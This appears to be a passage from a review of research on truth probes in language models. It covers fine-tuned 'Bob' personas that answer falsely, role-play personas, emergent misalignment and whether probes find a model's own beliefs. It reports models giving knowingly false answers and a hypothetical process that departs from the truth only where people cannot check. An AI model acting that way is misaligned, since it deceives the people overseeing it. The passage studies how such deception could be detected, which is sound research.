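In the middle layers, labelled probes' predictions usually stayed correct when the name changed to Bob, but in later layers they sometimes switched to Bob's answer, as the model's output did. The figures in the table come from the earliest layer where a probe did almost as well as it did at its best layer, judged on the kind of prompt it was fitted to. Choosing a layer this way requires no labels from Bob's prompts, so someone who distrusted a model could use this method too.

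CCS and PCA rarely switched to Bob's answers, which is encouraging. But the researchers also fitted them to all the prompts together, including Bob's, because these methods are meant to work on unlabelled data. The share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions then fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for PCA. This may be because mixing the two characters gives the methods more prominent differences to find besides the truth. Real text will also mix personas, and users won't know which persona produced which passage.

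The experiment shows that a persona can control a model's output without erasing the correct answer from its activations. A probe fitted to the correct answers in Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap. When the researchers applied probes fitted to Bob's answers in his prompts to Alice's prompts, the probes didn't follow the model's output. The researchers describe each persona's knowledge as persisting across contexts.

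None of this shows that the probes detect the model's own beliefs, because Alice is also a persona. Alice's answers are always correct, so a probe for Alice's answers would get the same score as a probe for the truth.

The researchers also changed few of each model's weights, and the two characters didn't have to share the network's capacity with many others. The researchers call it implausible that a network represents Jennifer Aniston's knowledge, for example, in most of the texts it processes. Bob is also easy to detect, because he gets easy questions wrong and his name always appears when he does. A model might instead always rely on a process that departs from the truth only where people can't check, a possibility the researchers leave to future work.

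The researchers also used these models to test a method that doesn't require deciding whose belief a probe has found. They recorded the scores that probes in every layer gave to Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question whose scores were far from this pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. It worked less well where the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that the method detects more than Bob's name. Such a detector could flag answers produced by an unfamiliar process, but it would miss a persona that had also produced the easy answers, because that persona's hard answers would look normal.

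### Truth probes during role-play

Bob's mistakes were rules added by fine-tuning, whereas a conspiracy theorist's beliefs come from pre-training. In the role-play tests by von Klinski and colleagues, models played 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. Most of the earlier probes seemed to work at first, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But the false answers all followed a persona prompt and the true ones followed a prompt for a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same persona prompt.

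They also built tests to find out what the failing probes were tracking. In one, the model plays a persona such as Nora, who privately believes 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so. A probe that tracks the persona's beliefs will rate the false answer higher. In another, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rate a correct answer in the wrong brackets above a wrong answer in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

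| What the researchers fitted the probe to | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Private belief | Disobeyed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts, including answers that break an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

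A probe's failure under a shared persona prompt doesn't show that it found the persona's beliefs. The "Did you lie?" probe did worse than chance under such a prompt, even though it almost never followed Nora's beliefs. It may have tracked whether an answer complies with the prompt, since a true answer from a flat-earther is out of character. But that doesn't explain the result on Google's Gemma 4, where the same probe was nearly perfect on all the tests for such confusions and still scored only 0.171 under a shared persona prompt.

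The last row shows a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues fitted to simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Some of the examples included an instruction to answer falsely, but the labels still marked the factual answer as true, so the obedient answer was labelled false. The probe scored 0.900 or above with all three models, whether or not the answers shared a prompt. This is the best evidence so far that a simple probe can read something other than the active persona's beliefs.

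Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what the helpful assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question and discarded questions that the assistant got wrong. The assistant's beliefs therefore match the truth on every remaining question, as do those of any well-informed person. So the test can distinguish the model's beliefs from those of a misinformed persona, such as a flat-earther, but not from those of a well-informed one, such as an astronomer.

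Deeper training can blur the boundary between a role and the model's own beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues found that 300 in-character answers barely moved a truth probe's scores. They also tried heavier methods on the same Llama model and measured how much the scores of false claims rose on the same 0-to-1 scale. They then had the model assert a false claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked other questions whose answers depended on the claim.

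| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Training on a written description of the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training on narrow harmful material | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Its claims include denials of historical atrocities, so they differ from those in the other two rows. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that light training selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview. If so, the same false claim could be an attributed belief before training and the model's own belief afterwards.

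### Where the network keeps the two kinds of belief

The role-play results also provide some evidence that a network encodes the two kinds of belief differently. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted one probe to separate true statements from false ones, and another to separate falsehoods a historical figure would have accepted from those the figure would have rejected. The probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles (cosine −0.003), so the network can represent "true" and "this person would accept it" as different properties. This falls short of the demonstration that Farquhar and colleagues asked for, because nothing about the "true" direction identifies it as the model's own, and researchers can tell which direction is which only from the labels used to fit the probes.

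Work on stories gives mixed evidence on whether models store a character's beliefs separately from the truth. Zhu and colleagues found that only a small group of the network parts that tracked the truth also tracked a character's belief, which suggests partly separate storage. But Steele and colleagues found that the network used the same slot for believed and real colours. They conjecture that it also uses this slot for counterfactuals and pictures.

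If they are right, a probe that reads only the slot can't be used to determine whose belief it has found, however accurate it is. Researchers would have to read the part that selects between belief and reality, and look for a setting that marks something as true rather than as what Anna believes. Finding one that worked across subjects would be progress. But the stories supply their own facts, and nobody has shown that the same setting governs what the network learned in pre-training.

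### Which beliefs the model uses

Where a belief is stored may matter less than what the network does with it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a representation in a language model belief-like, all of which come in degrees:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it obeys logic and probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
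- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model tends to rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing text.

Beliefs that a model attributes to someone else can meet the first three criteria. Alice's beliefs are accurate on settled questions and coherent, and a single direction might represent them on every subject she has views about. Use seems more promising, because a model's own beliefs should affect much of what it writes, while Alice's should matter mainly when the text concerns her.

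Herrmann and Levinstein describe a hypothetical test. A user who wants to save money asks whether to buy a $50 record player or a similar one for $75. The researcher finds the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" and pushes it towards false. If the model now recommends the $75 player because it is cheaper, it was probably using that representation.

To interpret the result, the researcher has to know what the model is trying to do. Suppose it plays a dishonest salesman who wants to sell the more expensive player. Before the intervention, he recommends the $75 player. Afterwards, he believes the $50 player is more expensive and recommends that, so the customer gets good advice. Someone who thought the salesman was honest would conclude that the intervention had corrected a false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out more generally that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as a truth-teller,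 but lead the two to behave very differently.

Role-play adds another difficulty, because attributed beliefs also affect the output. When Zhu and colleagues pushed activations along a direction for a character's false belief, the model's answers about that character changed. A test that only checks whether an intervention changes something will therefore accept both kinds of belief. It would have to compare the effects across many prompts. Suppose a researcher could separately reverse the model's own belief that urate crystals cause gout and the belief it attributes to Alice. One would expect roughly this:

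| The model is writing | Reverse its own belief | Reverse Alice's belief |
|---|---|---|
| an assistant's answer about gout | Changes | Stays the same |
| a case history of a patient with these crystals | Changes | Stays the same |
| Alice's advice to a patient | Depends on how the network works out her view | Changes |

This pattern would distinguish the model's own belief from one character's, but perhaps not from a belief the model attributes to nearly everyone, because that belief would also affect many texts. The case history might help there, since it depends on what happens to a patient as well as on what people say. But doctors wrote the case histories in the training text, and they may have recorded what they expected to see.

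The quirky-model researchers tried a simpler intervention. They reflected the activations in Bob's prompts to reverse a probe's reading, then checked whether the model still gave Bob's answers. Directions from the average false case to the average true one affected the output much more than directions from other labelled probes. The effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where probes stayed most accurate when the name changed. A direction can therefore be good for reading the truth in Bob's prompts but have little visible effect on the model's answers to them.

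Some philosophers doubt that probes can identify a model's own beliefs at all. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that people can accept a claim as good enough to act on without believing it. An accepted claim also guides output and has to fit with other claims, so it could pass most tests for belief. But a belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. They therefore want researchers to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and observe what the model does.

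Acceptance describes role-play well, since a model playing a role writes as if the aether existed because the role requires it. The challenge from Sturgeon and colleagues is a partial version of the test Friedman and Duede want. After light training, the model often withdrew a false claim while staying in character, as one would expect if it had only accepted the claim without believing it. But the result is ambiguous because the model stayed in character. Darwin might well have reconsidered on hearing that many experts disagreed, so the retraction could be the model's prediction of how an open-minded scientist would respond.

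### Facts first, then the persona

Whether reversing the model's own belief would change Alice's advice depends on how the network computes her view. One possibility, which the quirky-models paper calls the "Chameleon" hypothesis, is that the network first represents the truth, or what some typical persona thinks, in every context. It then adjusts the result to suit whoever is speaking. The alternatives are that each persona's knowledge is present only in texts where that persona appears, or that every persona's knowledge is always present.

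There is good reason to expect something like this, because personas share most of their beliefs. A flat-earther agrees with most people about cooking, football and the capital of Australia. A network that stored a complete set of beliefs for each persona would repeat almost all of them thousands of times. It could instead store the facts once, with a short list of exceptions for each persona. Most fiction works the same way, since even in a story with dragons, water is usually wet and fire is usually hot.

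The middle-layer results fit the hypothesis, because probes there gave the true answer before later layers moved towards Bob's. The arithmetic tasks are weak evidence, since Bob's rule requires the true sum. To accept 658, the network has to work out 558 and add one to the first digit. The hemisphere and contradiction tasks are more informative, because Bob's rules for them don't require the right answer. In the hardest test, the best method recovered 92% and 86% of the gap on these tasks, so the network apparently still worked out the truth when producing Bob's answer didn't require it.

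Other results fit less well. The paper's account is that each persona's knowledge persists. If only the truth were present everywhere, probes for Bob's answers should have found none of them in Alice's prompts. Truth probes also don't always work best in the middle layers. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a truth probe to plain statements and used it on statements in a chat. On Llama 3.3 70B, it worked at layer 56 but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

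An intervention could test the hypothesis more directly. If a flat-earther is a small adjustment to shared facts, changing what the network represents as the capital of Australia should change the flat-earther's answer along with everyone else's. If the flat-earther has a separate store of beliefs, that answer should stay the same. The quirky-models paper suggests, as future work, altering the representation of Alice's knowledge to see whether Bob's answers change.

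Even a clear success would leave some doubt about whether the truth or a typical persona is at the centre. The hypothesis allows for either, and the paper considers a typical persona good news only if it tends to be truthful. For example, a typical persona might repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and specialists would be the exceptions. A researcher who read the middle layers would then find the most widely shared belief instead of the truth.

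### If there are only personas

All of these tests assume that a model has beliefs of its own to find. Farquhar and colleagues mention the possibility that language models only ever simulate characters, which would make it even less likely that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of the characters it simulates. The argument is simplest for a model without post-training. Developers trained it only to predict text that people produced, so everything it computes serves to imitate some writer. Post-training then makes one character, the assistant, much more likely to appear. On this view, the model has no beliefs apart from those of its characters.

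One reply is that predicting text often requires facts that no character has. Suppose two friends in a story each think the other has locked the shop, but the reader knows that neither did. The network has to predict that the door will be unlocked in the morning, although both friends expect it to be locked. Someone who thinks there are only personas can answer that the narrator knew about the door, and that the network is imitating the narrator. But the network could use the same information about doors and locks to imitate any narrator, so it gains nothing by learning it again for each one.

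So part of the dispute is about definitions. If we define a model's own beliefs in terms of the information behind its successful predictions, no one inside the network has to hold them. In this sense, the model has its own beliefs if thousands of personas draw on one shared store of facts, even if every sentence it writes is in character, but not if each persona has an entirely separate store. The flat-earther test would help determine whether the store is shared or separate.

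Another response is to identify the model's beliefs with the assistant's, as von Klinski and colleagues do. Researchers can then find out what the model believes by asking the assistant, as long as it has no reason to lie. But this makes a probe least useful when people most need it, such as when post-training has taught the assistant to repeat its labellers' mistakes. Those mistakes would count as the model's beliefs, even if the network also carried the information to correct them.

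Even if we gave up on the model's own beliefs, we would still have to decide which simulated character to trust. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these characters may disagree about important predictions, and that the few answers people can check may not show which character is right. For example, someone who only wants to know whether the molecule slows arthritis has to choose between Alice and a more optimistic colleague.

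The objection may also be right about some questions and wrong about others. The same information about gravity helps predict nearly every text that depends on it, so training should favor a network that stores this information once and uses it for every speaker. But no training text depends on whether the untested molecule works. The network might still work out an answer from what it has learned about similar molecules, and that answer would be its own belief. Or it might work out only what Alice and her colleague would each say, in which case even a perfect method would find only those two opinions about the molecule.
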